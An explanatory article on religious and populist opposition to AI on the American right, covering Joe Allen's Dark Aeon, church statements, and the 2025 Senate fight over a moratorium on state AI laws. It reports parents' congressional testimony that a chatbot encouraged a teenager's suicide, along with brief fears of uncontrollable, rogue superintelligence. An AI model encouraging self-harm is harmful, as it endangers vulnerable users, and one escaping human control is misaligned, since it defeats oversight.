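# Religious conservatives and populists opposing AI in United States politics

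## How the religious and populist objections took shape

Part of the American right opposes the rapid development of artificial intelligence (AI). Some argue from religious belief, some from populism, a politics that sets ordinary people against elites, and many from both. Most of them belong to the coalition that elected Donald Trump, whose administration has mostly favoured the AI industry, so they often argue with their own allies.

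The best known of these opponents is Steve Bannon, who was Trump's chief strategist in 2017 and hosts *War Room*, a political talk show that urges its audience to contact legislators. Blaze Media reported that he calls AI "the central issue of our time". Joe Allen became the show's "transhumanism editor" in 2021. Allen had worked for about fifteen years as a rigger, hanging lights and sound equipment above arena stages, and had a master's degree from Boston University, where he studied religion through cognitive science and human evolution. He said on a radio programme of the conservative magazine The Federalist that Bannon hired him after reading one of Allen's articles, on digital immortality.

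Churches form a separate group of critics. The Southern Baptist Convention, the country's largest Protestant denomination, and the Vatican have both taken formal positions on AI. A group of evangelical ministers wrote to the White House about AI in May 2025.

All of them face what commentators call the tech right, the investors, founders and officials allied with Trump who want rapid AI development with few rules. In *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*, Woolf names Elon Musk and the investors Marc Andreessen and Peter Thiel among its leading figures. In January 2026 a White House reporter counted four coalitions competing for Trump's attention on AI. Three had united against the fourth, led by Andreessen, according to Perrotta (2026) in *Daily Signal Reporter Discusses White House's AI Divide With Steve Bannon*.

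### Who accepts which label

Religious conservatives base their political positions on traditional religious teaching. The populist right defines itself against elites, including large technology companies, and its members need not be religious. Christian nationalists believe that the United States is a Christian nation and should be governed as one.

Some politicians who oppose the AI industry call themselves Christian nationalists. Marjorie Taylor Greene, then a Republican congresswoman from Georgia, adopted the label in 2022, and Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri did so in a speech in July 2024. Many others whom journalists and scholars describe this way reject the label. Russell Moore, who led the Southern Baptists' public policy arm when it published its statement on AI in 2019, has campaigned against Christian nationalism for years.

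Bannon calls himself a populist. His break with the tech right began partly over immigration. In a January 2025 interview, OPB's *Steve Bannon says MAGA populism will win* (2025), he opposed the H-1B visas that technology companies use to hire skilled foreigners. He had already called Musk "evil" in that dispute. He said the billionaires at Trump's inauguration had come because Trump's movement "broke them".

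Allen is harder to classify. He told Woolf that he is a "heterodox Christian" and not a fundamentalist. In a 2023 interview with the British podcast Hearts of Oak, he said he often avoids calling himself a Christian because he falls so far short of the forgiveness and charity that Jesus demanded. He was also sceptical of the "cult of personality" around Trump.

### The argument of *Dark Aeon*

Allen's *Dark Aeon* (2023), published that August with a foreword by Bannon, is about transhumanism. The word usually means the view that people should use technology to overcome human biological limits, including by merging with machines. Allen uses it more broadly, for "the great merger of humankind with the Machine", which he says began with billions of people using smartphones and will go on to wire human brains to AI. This lets him treat a phone, a chatbot and a brain implant as stages of one development.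 One could object that hardly anyone who buys a phone wants to leave humanity behind. Allen answers in an essay for The American Spectator, reposted on joebot.xyz as *Techno-Religion Will Snare the Unbeliever* (2024), that the people selling the technology believe in transhumanism even if their customers don't.

Allen then argues that transhumanism is a rival religion. His fullest short account is "A Deal With the Digital Devil", a June 2023 essay in the conservative magazine Chronicles. In his telling, transhumanism replaces Genesis with evolution, treats death as a technical problem, and offers a digital copy of the mind in place of resurrection. Its apocalypse is the Singularity, the moment when machines surpass human abilities. Allen calls this a "materialist inversion" of spiritual hopes.

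Allen also compares transhumanism with Gnosticism, a family of ancient religious movements whose followers believed that a lesser, half-blind god had made the material world and that secret knowledge could free the soul from it. The "Aeon" of the title refers partly to the spirits of Gnostic myth. But Allen sees a difference between the two creeds, because Gnostics wanted to escape matter, whereas transhumanists want to rebuild it to gain what was promised in heaven.

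Allen explains why such a religion should appear now by arguing that, if there is no God, the human brain is the highest known intelligence, but people still want something higher. AI, he says, offers it in a form they can see and talk to. His evidence is what technologists have written. Guillaume Verdon, a founder of the pro-technology movement "effective accelerationism", hoped that its ideas could fill a "religion-shaped void", which fits Allen's case closely. Sam Altman's 2013 observation that the best founders are building "something closer to a religion" fits less well, because it concerned companies in general and came two years before he co-founded OpenAI. The quotations show that some influential people think of AI in religious terms, but they are poor evidence of what the engineers think and worse evidence of what the public thinks. The theologian Michael Horton distinguishes between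 these groups more carefully than Allen does. In *AI*, Horton (2026) grants that AI is just a tool for most people but argues that some of its leaders hold an explicit theology that plunders and twists the Christian one.

AI is at the top of Allen's system because it creates the pressure to merge with machines. Musk has argued that people will need brain implants to keep up with superintelligence, meaning AI that would far outperform humans at essentially all mental tasks. Allen takes this as a warning of compulsion. Academy of Ideas' *The Darkside of AI* (2025) quotes passages from his book predicting that the masses will have to merge with machines that a handful of inventors built and elites control. This would not require a law, because people cannot really refuse a technology they need to work, pay or study. Allen does not think anyone is directing the process. He told Hearts of Oak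 that it was "worse than a conspiracy", since the ambition behind it would reappear in Shenzhen if someone shut down Silicon Valley.

His ideas for responding to it are less developed. The book closes with an appendix called "My 55-Point Plan to Stay Human". In the podcast interview he pointed to spiritual renewal and an obstinate habit of saying no, which he said people had practised during the pandemic. He admitted that he had no definite answer for someone who refuses digital money in a society that accepts nothing else. He is bleaker in the Chronicles essay, where he argues that conservatives who withdraw will watch others shape the world, while those who take up the technology in order to win will be changed by it. "There may be no middle path," he concludes. His remedies in 2023 were personal and communal. He turned to organised politics later, when he helped to start the campaign group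 Humans First with staff of the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic AI risk.

Allen differs from many of the researchers in that field on how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe. In 2023 hundreds of experts signed a one-sentence CAIS statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. According to Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI*, Allen was never convinced that AI would bring collective ruin, but he thought the warnings, even if exaggerated, were compelling enough to build a movement on. He does not rule out disaster. In *Faith Based Futurism*, an autumn 2024 essay on joebot.xyz, he compares himself to a wavering atheist looking at a megachurch. The god may not exist, but the temple, the money and the preacher's power over the congregation are real. Allen's case against the AI companies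 therefore does not depend on superintelligence arriving, and it gives him less reason than the researchers have to care about the technical work of making such a system safe.

### Four objections and what each one assumes

Several distinct complaints run together in *Dark Aeon*. Other critics make them separately, and some of them need no religious belief.

One religious objection starts from the biblical teaching that God made humans in his image and gave them a unique dignity and place in creation. On this view, nobody should build something meant to take that place. Brendan Steinhauser, a former organiser in the conservative Tea Party movement who now runs the Alliance for Secure AI, a nonprofit that urges caution, told Woolf that this idea is the crux of the matter on the right, and that humans are "not to be superseded by anything else". J. R. Miller, president of the Center for Cultural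 Apologetics, uses the same doctrine against transhumanism, asking how a technology designed to eliminate humanity could be said to save it (Miller 2022).

How much this proves depends on what the image of God is, and Lumbreras (2022), in *Does Artificial Intelligence Change Our Understanding of the Imago Dei?*, notes that the meaning is unclear. If the image is the power to reason, a machine that reasons better threatens it. An essay in the conservative Claremont Review of Books locates the image in the union of a created body and soul. On this view, a machine has neither, so no gain in its abilities could make it a rival, and the only danger is that people will forget the difference. A third reading treats the image as an office, in which God gave humans charge of the earth. This reading gives the strongest objection to superintelligence, because a machine that ran human affairs would hold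 that office whether or not it had a soul. Secular readers can also value human self-government, but the claim that God assigned it to humans is religious.

Allen makes the charge of blasphemy most plainly. He told Woolf that building a mind greater than the human one, "a de facto God", was among the most blasphemous things a person could attempt. An essay in The American Mind (2024), another conservative journal, likens AI builders who talk of "creating god" to the builders of the Tower of Babel. The argument holds only if God exists, worship belongs to God alone, and the builders really intend a substitute, so it doesn't apply to an engineer who wants a better cancer test. The charge of idolatry is against users. Allen expects people to fall into it gradually, calling AI a tool, then a teacher, a friend, a lover and finally God. He thinks atheists should be disturbed too. They could be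 disturbed by people handing their judgement to a machine, though they would have no reason to call it a sin.

Bannon's main complaint is that a few companies hold power over the technology and will keep most of the gains, while workers and citizens will have little say. He told the news site Axios in May 2025 that AI would wipe out the entry-level office jobs that people in their twenties depend on, and he campaigned that year against a proposal in Congress to stop states enforcing their AI laws. Allen adds a concern about political freedom. He told Hearts of Oak that truckers can drive to a capital in protest, but once trucks drive themselves, whoever runs the system can stop the convoy with a switch. These objections don't depend on religious belief, and Allen acknowledges that the left also objects to billionaires directing human evolution.

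Bannon does use biblical imagery in his argument. On one broadcast he called a group of AI executives, including Musk and Altman, the "four horsemen of the apocalypse", as Salon's *Summoning the demon* (2025) reported. He has also shared Allen's religious interpretation, describing transhumanism in an early broadcast as "a religion of the technocratic elite", according to *Steve Bannon's latest crackpot theory* by Media Matters, a liberal watchdog group hostile to him. His fear was more practical in *An Interview with Steve Bannon*, published by the student magazine The Harvard Salient. He said that AI, robotics, gene editing and advanced chips were converging, and that parents would soon face "horrible decisions" about whether to have enhanced children.

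The objection about children rests on the fewest premises. It holds that children cannot judge these products for themselves, that companies have released them without showing that they are safe for the young, and that the state has a duty to step in. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas who spent more than twenty years as a teacher and school counsellor, told Woolf that "we don't beta-test on our kids". In September 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old who had died by suicide, testified to Congress that a chatbot had encouraged him. They are suing OpenAI. Allen worries about a slower harm that is harder to test for. He thinks children taught by chatbots will come to assume that the machine has the best answers, and will never learn skills they would need if it failed. Paxton, who asks for much less than Allen does, wants Texas to keep its "light touch" on regulation,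 with guardrails where children are concerned.

### Church statements and Christian replies

The formal church documents share Allen's starting point about human dignity but reach more moderate conclusions. In April 2019 the Southern Baptists' policy arm published *Artificial Intelligence: An Evangelical Statement of Principles*, twelve articles signed by dozens of evangelical leaders. The signers described making AI as an expression of the creative ability God gave humans, and using it properly as a form of obedience. They said that no one should use technology to usurp the stewardship God entrusted to humanity, or credit a machine with human worth or moral agency. They also denied that AI could ever equal the value of a human being, who bears God's image. They held that doctrine in full, and drew from it a limit on the use of AI rather than a call for a halt.

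Delegates to the Southern Baptist Convention's annual meeting took a similar position in June 2023, seven months after the release of ChatGPT. Their resolution called on leaders in government and industry to develop and regulate AI with great care, and asked Christians to respond with hope, avoiding both fear and uncritical enthusiasm. Such resolutions express the view of one meeting and do not bind congregations. *Antiqua et Nova*, a note that two Vatican departments issued in January 2025, is closer to Allen on one point. It warns that anyone who looks to AI for a greater being to depend on is committing idolatry. It also welcomes technology as part of human cooperation with God in creation.

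This view of AI as a tool to be stewarded is the most common Christian reply to Allen, and it has scriptural support. The Gospel Coalition's *AI Impressive, Not Transcendent* draws on a passage in Isaiah about a man who burns half a log to keep warm and carves the rest into a god. The wood is the same in both uses, so the sin lies in what the man does with it. This is a good answer to the claim that powerful AI is idolatrous in itself, but a weaker answer to Allen's point about compulsion, because the man in Isaiah was free to leave the log alone.

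The theologian Miroslav Volf makes a criticism that is compatible with using AI. He argues in Christianity Today (2025) that people cannot learn from technology who they ought to be, and that those who hope to become gods through it have misunderstood God, who in Jesus took on human limits to serve.

A few believers welcome transhumanism outright. The BTS Center's *Prophets of the Digital Divine* describes how the Christian Transhumanist Association and the Mormon Transhumanist Association see technology as a way for humans to create alongside God. Lincoln Cannon, a founder of the Mormon group, complains that critics attack a caricature. His *Postsecular Christian Transhumanism* (2026) defines transhumanism as the ethical use of technology to enhance human abilities and rejects the idea that it must mean escaping dependence on God. The conservative writer Wesley J. Smith, quoted in Mind Matters'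 *AI as Refashioned Religion* (2023), argues that the two creeds contradict each other, since transhumanism is materialist and expects people to achieve immortality for themselves, while Christianity receives it as God's mercy. His argument works against Ray Kurzweil, the Google engineer who predicts a Singularity by 2045, but against Cannon it mostly assumes what is in dispute. Miller makes the better argument that Christian transhumanists offer no stable account of what a person is and therefore have no basis for human rights.

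Peter Thiel has made the opposite religious argument, that people who want to restrain technology prepare the way for the Antichrist, a deceiver who in Christian tradition will rule before Christ returns. In four private lectures in San Francisco in September and October 2025, recordings of which several newspapers obtained, Thiel argued that such a figure would today gain power by talking constantly about catastrophe and promising safety from it. He said that stopping a dangerous technology everywhere would take a world government, which the Antichrist needs. As examples of people preparing the way, he named the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who wants a worldwide halt to superintelligence.

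Thiel has large investments in the industry that such restraint would affect, though that does not make his argument wrong. The argument is weakest in claiming that restraint leads to a single world ruler, since countries have limited nuclear and biological weapons by treaty without creating one. Allen fears the same ruler but expects him to rise through technology rather than through restraints on it. He told Hearts of Oak that paying with a scan of one's palm was "clearly resonant with the mark of the beast", the sign without which, in the Book of Revelation, nobody can buy or sell. Thiel's warning has some relevance to proposals for a global ban, but very little to a state law about chatbots and children, because state laws spread power over AI among fifty legislatures.

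## The fight over blocking state AI laws, May to December 2025

In May 2025 House Republicans added a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state and local AI laws to President Trump's tax and spending bill, the One Big Beautiful Bill. The moratorium was a form of preemption, in which federal law overrides state law on the same subject. Bannon campaigned against it on *War Room*, and a group of faith leaders wrote to Congress opposing it. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

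### What the moratorium would have done

According to Tech Policy Press, the House text covered any state or local law regulating AI models, AI systems or "automated decision systems". It would have barred enforcement of existing laws as well as new ones. Sullivan (2025), in *A Federal AI Power Move... without a Real Preemption Clause*, warned that it could wipe out dozens of existing laws, including protections against biased hiring software. Laws that treat AI like any other product would have survived, so a state could still have sued an AI company for ordinary fraud.

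Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a conservative-leaning think tank, had proposed such a pause in 2024. Putting it in a budget bill made it easier to pass, because the Senate can approve such a bill by a simple majority instead of the 60 votes most legislation needs. But Senate rules bar budget bills from including measures that are mainly about something else. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, who chaired the commerce committee, therefore turned the ban into a condition on federal money (The Texas Tribune, 2025). Under the version he released on June 5, a state could share in a new $500 million fund for AI infrastructure only if it stopped regulating AI for ten years. The Senate's parliamentarian, who advises on the rules, accepted this.

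The new money was to go through an existing $42.45 billion programme for extending broadband. Cruz maintained that only the $500 million was at stake. Bullock and Arnold (2025), two lawyers at the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), disagreed in *The AI Moratorium*. They pointed to a new provision that let the Commerce Department withdraw broadband grants from any state that broke the condition. A state that accepted some of the new money and later broke the condition, even by accident, could have lost its earlier grant too. Refusing the new money would not have made a state entirely safe, because if the department took back an old grant for another reason, such as poor performance, it could award that money again only to a state that complied. Bullock and Arnold also thought private companies could probably sue to stop a state from enforcing its AI laws.

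Cruz's redraft solved his procedural problem, but his opponents could now tell senators from rural states that the clause put their states' broadband at risk.

### One set of rules and the race with China

Thierer made the case for the moratorium to a House subcommittee the day before the House vote. In his *Testimony, Hearing on "AI Regulation and the Future of US Leadership"* (2025), he said legislators had introduced more than 1,000 AI bills in less than five months. He asked the subcommittee to imagine an entrepreneur in a dorm room or garage facing hundreds of different definitions and compliance rules. He argued that a patchwork of state laws does most harm to small companies, because large ones can pay lawyers to deal with it, and that consumer protection, civil rights and product liability laws already covered most harms from AI. He cited two precedents, both much narrower than a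 freeze on every state law aimed at AI: a 1998 law that stopped states from imposing certain taxes on internet access and online commerce, and a 2004 law that held back regulation of commercial human spaceflight.

Cruz put more weight on China. He told the Daily Caller News Foundation that if the United States lost the AI race, "the Chinese communists" would dominate the economy for a generation. He credited the light regulation of the 1990s with putting American internet companies ahead of European ones. He also appealed to conservatives' distrust of Democratic states, saying Colorado's AI law "turns AI into the left's DEI police" (diversity, equity and inclusion). The comparison with Europe gives some support to light regulation, but European companies had other disadvantages, and Cruz did not show that state laws were slowing the leading American AI companies.

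David Sacks, the White House AI czar, made the argument most fully in December, when Republicans were resisting a second attempt at preemption. He wrote that a company may develop a model in one state, train it in another and run it in a third, which makes AI interstate commerce that the Constitution lets Congress regulate. MRC Free Speech America (2025), a conservative media watchdog, also reported his warning to Republican states that their laws against political bias in AI would achieve little while California had more market power and closer ties to the industry. In January 2026 Sacks told an audience at Davos that the country could lose the race "if we have 1,200 different AI laws in the states", according to Fortune's *David Sacks warns America could lose the AI race because of pessimism* (2026). That figure is close to the number of bills introduced, and most bills never become law.

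Conservative opponents mostly accepted the goal of beating China. In AP's *How a GOP Rift Over Tech Regulation Doomed a Ban* (2025), Daniel Cochrane of the Heritage Foundation, a leading conservative think tank, said "we just have different prescriptions for doing so." Eric Lucero, a Republican legislator in Minnesota, told the AP that many other industries already cope with different state and local rules.

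Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee made a more damaging reply when she pointed out that Congress had repeatedly failed to pass a national standard. The moratorium would have removed state rules without replacing them. A patchwork of state laws is a better reason to pass a single federal law than to go ten years without AI-specific rules, especially when Congress can override a particular state law once it causes trouble. In *On AI, Congress Just Provided a Huge Win* (2025), Blackburn argued that the states should act first so that Congress could choose among the results.

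She and Cruz also disagreed about what the clause covered. Tennessee's ELVIS Act protects musicians from AI imitations of their voices. Cruz said the moratorium "explicitly and unambiguously" exempted the act as a law of general application, but Jonathan Skrmetti, the state's Republican attorney general, thought the definitions were broad enough to endanger it.

### How the opposition grew

The House passed the bill on May 22 by 215 votes to 214. Many members seem to have paid little attention to the AI clause. On June 3 Marjorie Taylor Greene admitted that she hadn't known it was there. She said she would vote against the bill if it came back from the Senate with the clause still in it, a threat that mattered because the bill had passed by only one vote.

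State Republicans objected next. Woolf reported that Governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas and sixteen other Republican governors wrote that they supported the bill and American "AI dominance" but not "a provision that takes away states' powers to protect our citizens". Blackburn said 37 state attorneys general opposed the provision, while Inside Privacy's *Senate nixes state AI enforcement moratorium for now* reported 40, along with legislators from all fifty states. Angela Paxton asked Texas's two U.S. senators to remove the clause because it would block child protections the state legislature had just passed.

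By late June four Republican senators openly opposed the moratorium: Blackburn, Josh Hawley of Missouri, Rand Paul of Kentucky and Ron Johnson of Wisconsin. Hawley went on Bannon's show on June 24 and promised to strip the moratorium from the bill. Nearly all of the Senate's 47 Democrats also opposed it, so Cruz could lose very few of the 53 Republicans.

On Sunday, June 29, Cruz reached a compromise with Blackburn that cut the pause to five years and exempted some state laws on children's online safety and on the use of a person's voice or image. Cruz said Trump called it "a terrific agreement", according to Andrews in *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through*. Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?*, citing Politico, reported that Blackburn agreed partly because she thought Cruz would then be more likely to advance her Kids Online Safety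 Act.

The exemptions protected a state law only if it did not place a "disproportionate burden" on AI. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a group that lobbies for AI safeguards, said this loophole left many child safety laws, and even the ELVIS Act, open to being blocked. LawAI published a similar analysis that night, and on Monday several advocacy groups sent it to Senate leaders.

### The *War Room* campaign

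Mike Davis runs the Article III Project, a conservative legal group, and is close to Trump's circle. He phoned Bannon at eight on Monday morning and asked for the first hour of *War Room*. Bannon had assumed Blackburn's deal settled the matter. "It's actually worse than the original," Davis told him, according to *The unholy alliance that killed the AI moratorium*, Nguyen's July 2025 report for The Verge. The two men and their guests spent hours on air attacking what they called "AI amnesty" for technology companies and telling viewers to call their senators.

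Davis said afterwards that "3,000 people made 9,000 contacts" with their senators. This is his own count, and Nguyen reported no other. It would average ninety contacts per senator.

Bannon also phoned Blackburn that morning and told her his audience would support her if she dropped the deal. At about 6 p.m. he announced on air that she had done so. A Republican aide was still denying this to reporters, but two hours later Blackburn said publicly that the provision was "not acceptable" because it could let large technology companies "exploit kids, creators, and conservatives". She then filed an amendment to delete it, with the Democrat Maria Cantwell as co-sponsor.

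Bannon clearly knew of Blackburn's decision early, but it is less certain that he caused it. Her office denied that he had persuaded her, and the legal criticism of the exemptions reached the Senate on the same day as his campaign. Jason Van Beek of the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that campaigns against the development of uncontrollable AI, told Nguyen that events "basically" went as Bannon and Davis described. Van Beek was not a neutral witness, because FLI had wanted the same result.

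Davis told the AP that he had also texted Trump directly and advised him to stay neutral, while Sacks, Cruz and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick were pressing Trump to back the moratorium. Its supporters hoped that Trump would endorse it publicly overnight and win back Republicans, but he did not. His silence helped the opponents, though Davis is the only source for a link between that silence and his texts.

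### Why the vote was 99 to 1

The final count of 99 makes the opposition look much larger than it had been a few hours earlier. Nguyen counted Blackburn, Hawley and Paul with the Democrats and put the Senate at 50 to 50, not enough to pass the amendment. Susan Collins, a moderate Republican from Maine, then joined them. Nguyen's count leaves out Johnson, who had also opposed the moratorium, so the opponents may have had a vote or two to spare.

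Cruz gave up and backed the amendment to remove his own provision. The news report *Ted Cruz plan to punish states that regulate AI shot down* quoted him admitting that many senators "would prefer not to vote" on the question. Neil Chilson, a technology policy analyst, said that Republican leaders wanted a unanimous vote to reunite their members before the vote on the whole bill, which passed only when Vice President JD Vance broke a tie. He said the lopsided result was meant to show that it wasn't "the real count", but Thom Tillis of North Carolina prevented unanimity by voting no. Chilson called the fight "a really close win" for the moratorium's opponents. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who was glad the moratorium failed, accepted Chilson's explanation of the vote in *AI moratorium stripped from BBB*.

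Nguyen saw the 52 Republican votes as a show of the populists' power. Chilson's explanation fits Cruz's own vote better. The campaign may well have helped move the handful of Republicans who made defeat certain, but most of the others followed their leaders once the fight was lost.

### The faith leaders' letter

On June 23, a week before the vote, a working group of faith leaders called the Logos & Sofia coalition (2025) wrote to the leaders of both parties in Congress. The group asked them to remove the moratorium and reject any attempt to tie broadband money to it.

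The signers argued mainly from federalism. They wrote that those closest to a community are often best placed to judge its needs, and that states have long tried out policies that the country later adopted. They called the broadband condition "coercion". They also wanted a strong federal framework, as long as it strengthened the states' ability to act. They listed harms that states should be free to address, including sexual images made without consent and opaque software that makes decisions about workers.

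A secular consumer group could have signed most of this. The religious language is brief and mild. "We do not fear AI, but neither do we worship it," they wrote, describing AI as a tool to steward wisely. They did not mention the image of God, transhumanism or superintelligence, and they did not include Allen's objection to building greater-than-human minds at all. They said they were not asking Congress to halt progress.

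The signers also came from well outside the religious right. They included an imam at Duke University, the leaders of Mormon Women for Ethical Government, the founders of the Christian podcast Truth's Table, the heads of the National Latino Evangelical Coalition, and Walter Kim, president of the National Association of Evangelicals. Kim's association made the same practical request in a separate statement to its own members and readers, but added the missing theology, affirming that people, and not machines, are made in God's image.

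Two letters signed by Catholic bishops are weak evidence that the bishops campaigned against the moratorium. Committee chairmen of the US bishops' conference sent Congress a letter about AI on June 9, but it offered general ethical principles. The Christian Post's *Catholic bishops, Evangelical Latino group oppose Trump's Big Beautiful Bill* reported that another letter, signed by Catholic bishops and other faith leaders, objected to the bill's AI provisions, but the passages the article quoted or described in detail concerned deportation and cuts to aid for the poor. The release announcing that letter, the Center for Migration Studies' *The passage of the bill would be "a moral failure"*, described the same two objections.

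### What defeated it

Blackburn's conduct is the best evidence about motives, because hers was the vote that changed at the decisive moment. She was willing to accept a five-year pause when she believed it spared laws protecting children and artists, and she withdrew her support when critics argued that it did not. Her willingness to accept the compromise, even briefly, suggests that states' rights were not her only concern.

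Distrust of large technology companies explains why so many other conservatives were ready to join her. Thierer, who had reason to prefer a different explanation, told the AP that "the animus surrounding Big Tech" was "the differentiating factor". Much of the distrust came from anger at social media companies over what conservatives saw as censorship during the pandemic and around elections. States' rights gave the governors and attorneys general a reason to oppose a president they otherwise supported. The two arguments reinforced each other, since a senator who trusted neither Congress nor the companies to protect children had good reason to let the states do it.

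Religious lobbying probably added little on its own. Axios' *How advocates killed the AI moratorium* (2025) listed faith-based organisations among the opponents, alongside labour unions and more than a hundred consumer and children's groups. But Hawley and Greene had taken their positions before the coalition sent its letter, and Blackburn gave no religious reason for changing hers. The letter did show senators that people beyond technology specialists and Bannon's audience objected to the moratorium.

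Fear of an AI catastrophe had even less visible effect. Mowshowitz, who shares that fear, slightly overstated the case in writing that hardly anyone except the podcaster Joe Rogan had voiced it. Salon reported that Bannon had warned his viewers in June that a "Big Bang" in AI was coming, and the Alliance for Secure AI was preparing advertisements for conservative viewers about AI "going rogue". But the senators who changed the outcome talked about other things, and Transformer judged that a moratorium limited to laws on extreme risks would have passed. Groups worried about those risks helped more by building the coalition and finding flaws in the text than by arguing about catastrophe.

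### The defence bill and the executive order

In November, supporters of preemption tried again, with Trump's backing, to pass it by adding it to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill that Congress nearly always passes. The investor Marc Andreessen called a patchwork of fifty states' laws "a startup killer", according to NBC News' *From Steve Bannon to Elizabeth Warren, bipartisan backlash erupts*. Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida replied that "sneaking it into the defense bill is an insult to voters", and Bannon attacked the plan on *War Room*.

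On November 24, 43 faith leaders wrote to Congress under a new name, the Word & Wisdom coalition (2025). They reused most of the June letter but replaced the broadband passage with a complaint about slipping preemption into a must-pass bill. They cited the 99 to 1 vote as proof that Congress had already rejected preemption. This described the result fairly but made the summer's opposition sound more solid than it was.

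The list of signers had changed more than the text. The signers now included nineteen rabbis, the head of a Buddhist initiative on AI and, from the religious right, Mat Staver, founder of the Christian legal group Liberty Counsel. ARI publicised the letter in MacKenzie's *Coalition of Faith Leaders Oppose AI Law Preemption*, along with a poll by the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group. In the poll, Americans opposed adding preemption to the defence bill by three to one. The institute was itself involved in the fight, since one of its senior fellows had signed the letter, but the result was consistent with the broad opposition in Congress and the states.

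Sacks offered some concessions, saying that a federal standard would still let states protect children and regulate local AI infrastructure, but Congress left preemption out of the defence bill. On December 11 Trump instead signed an executive order against state AI laws.

An executive order directs federal agencies but cannot repeal a state law or excuse a company from obeying one. To override a state law, the administration needs an act of Congress, a federal rule authorised by such an act, or a court ruling that the state law is unconstitutional. In November the president had threatened to sue states that passed AI laws and to cut their federal funding, UnHerd (2025) reported. A lawsuit succeeds only if a judge agrees, and the president can withhold money only where Congress allows it. Even so, either threat could make a legislature hesitate, especially in a small state that depends on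 federal grants. The day after the order, Sacks said the administration was moving towards a common standard that it would develop with Congress, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Czar Unsure on Targeting California* (2025).

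## Faith leaders and the call to prohibit superintelligence, May to October 2025

While senators fought over which governments could regulate AI, some religious leaders had begun to ask whether anyone should build superintelligence. On May 21, 2025, the day before the House passed the moratorium, the evangelical ministers Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez published an open letter asking Trump to set up an advisory council on AI. Five months later, Moore signed a public call to prohibit superintelligence.

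### The letter to Trump

Both ministers had worked with Trump before. Perrigo reports in *With Letter to Trump, Evangelical Leaders Join the AI Debate* that Rodriguez, who leads the National Hispanic Christian Leadership Conference, spoke at Trump's 2017 inauguration. Moore, who founded a public relations firm, sat on an evangelical board for Trump's first campaign. Other signers included Doug Clay, head of the Assemblies of God, a large Pentecostal denomination, and Tim Clinton, president of the American Association of Christian Counselors.

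The letter appeared on the Future of Life Institute's website as *Christianity in the Age of AI* (2025). Its signers told Trump that he led the world "by Divine Providence" at the moment AI arrived. They asked him to convene a council, or use an existing one, where ethicists, people of faith and others without a commercial motive could consider what AI should do as well as what it can do. They requested no new law and did not mention the moratorium. They also said virtually all religious traditions warn against a world without work. That is too sweeping, since Genesis presents hard toil as a curse, though Adam also tends the garden before the Fall.

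The signers agreed with the White House that AI should not slow down. They wrote of the race with other countries: "There is no alternative. We must win." They wanted the country to quickly build AI for medicine and other practical uses. Their one firm limit was that it should stay away from "autonomous smarter-than-human machines that nobody knows how to control".

Moore described himself as "both an AI accelerationist and also an AI alarmist" in The Christian Post's *Evangelicals urge 'AI President' Trump to launch advisory council*. He wanted the advisory council to be non-partisan and free of lobbyists. The dangers he listed included AI weapons, lost office jobs and uncontrollable machines. He also feared overreaction, and complained that "bad, paranoid policy" had stopped nuclear power in the United States for thirty years.

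### The National Conservatism Conference

Moore and Rodriguez wrote as admirers of the president. The mood was much angrier in early September at the National Conservatism Conference, an annual meeting in Washington of politicians and intellectuals on the nationalist right. Nguyen reported in *MAGA populists call for holy war against Big Tech* that nearly half of the panels dealt with technology. Rachel Bovard of the Conservative Partnership Institute, a training and networking group, said in the opening speech that a person could not be both a transhumanist and a conservative.

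Senator Hawley connected the religious argument with the one about jobs. In extracts his office published as *ICYMI* (2025), he cited a chief executive's prediction that half of entry-level office jobs could disappear within five years, and said AI was entrenching the world's most powerful people. He then argued that humans are "creatures—not gods", and that because there is only one God, Americans let no class of men rule over them. By this reasoning, a small group that governs everyone else through AI takes a place that belongs to God. Hawley's remedies were much milder than his language, consisting of strict technical standards to protect minors and serious thought about age checks for chatbots. The Daily Signal's *6 Takeaways From the National Conservatism Conference* (2025) quoted him asking that AI "empower Americans, not destroy their rights or their jobs or their lives".

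Michael Toscano, who directs the Family First Technology Initiative, wanted conservatives to work with labour unions, which he said had long experience of technological change. He also attacked the argument that the United States must beat China in AI. In his view, Americans would have to give up everything to win, including a happier future for their children.

The harshest speaker was Geoffrey Miller, a psychologist at the University of New Mexico, who called AI developers "traitors to our nation, apostates to our faith, and threats to our kids". He had come to persuade conservatives to support a worldwide shutdown of work on superintelligence, which he described as a false god and said would put everyone out of work. Miller has followed the debate over AI risk for years and calls himself an agnostic, so his speech shows that religious language does not prove a religious motive.

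Later that day Miller confronted Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of Palantir, a company that sells data and AI software to the government. Sankar conceded that Silicon Valley's secular culture had filled a "God-shaped hole" with belief in artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match human experts at any task. But he denied that the technology had to lead to "a transhumanist future". He described AI as a uniquely American achievement that enterprising workers could use and that could spread American values. This is a fair answer to Bovard, because people can use a product without sharing its maker's beliefs. It is a weaker answer to Hawley, whose complaint about jobs and power doesn't depend on whether AI engineers are religious.

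Some critics of the industry made a similar distinction. Brad Littlejohn of the conservative think tank American Compass wrote in WORLD's *The right's looming war over AI* that one may denounce an ideology or a business model without denouncing the technology. Dean Ball, who had recently left the White House after leading the drafting of its AI Action Plan, doubted that everyone at the conference wanted to make that distinction. He told Nguyen that conservatives could have a reasonable discussion about making chatbots safer for children, but not if the real aim was a "religious war against technology and technologists".

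Bannon gave the closing speech. He said AI might have "tremendous upsides" but compared it to a bottomless pit and said nobody understood its dangers. He questioned whether the people building it in Silicon Valley were loyal to the United States, and said he did not want them "making decisions for the American people". The crowd applauded. The industry uses rivalry with China to justify its speed, and Bannon took that rivalry seriously too, calling in the same speech for an immediate economic break with China.

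Despite the applause, the industry was still on good terms with Trump. WORLD reported that on the day of Hawley's speech, about two dozen technology leaders dined with the president a few blocks away, and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta sat next to him.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

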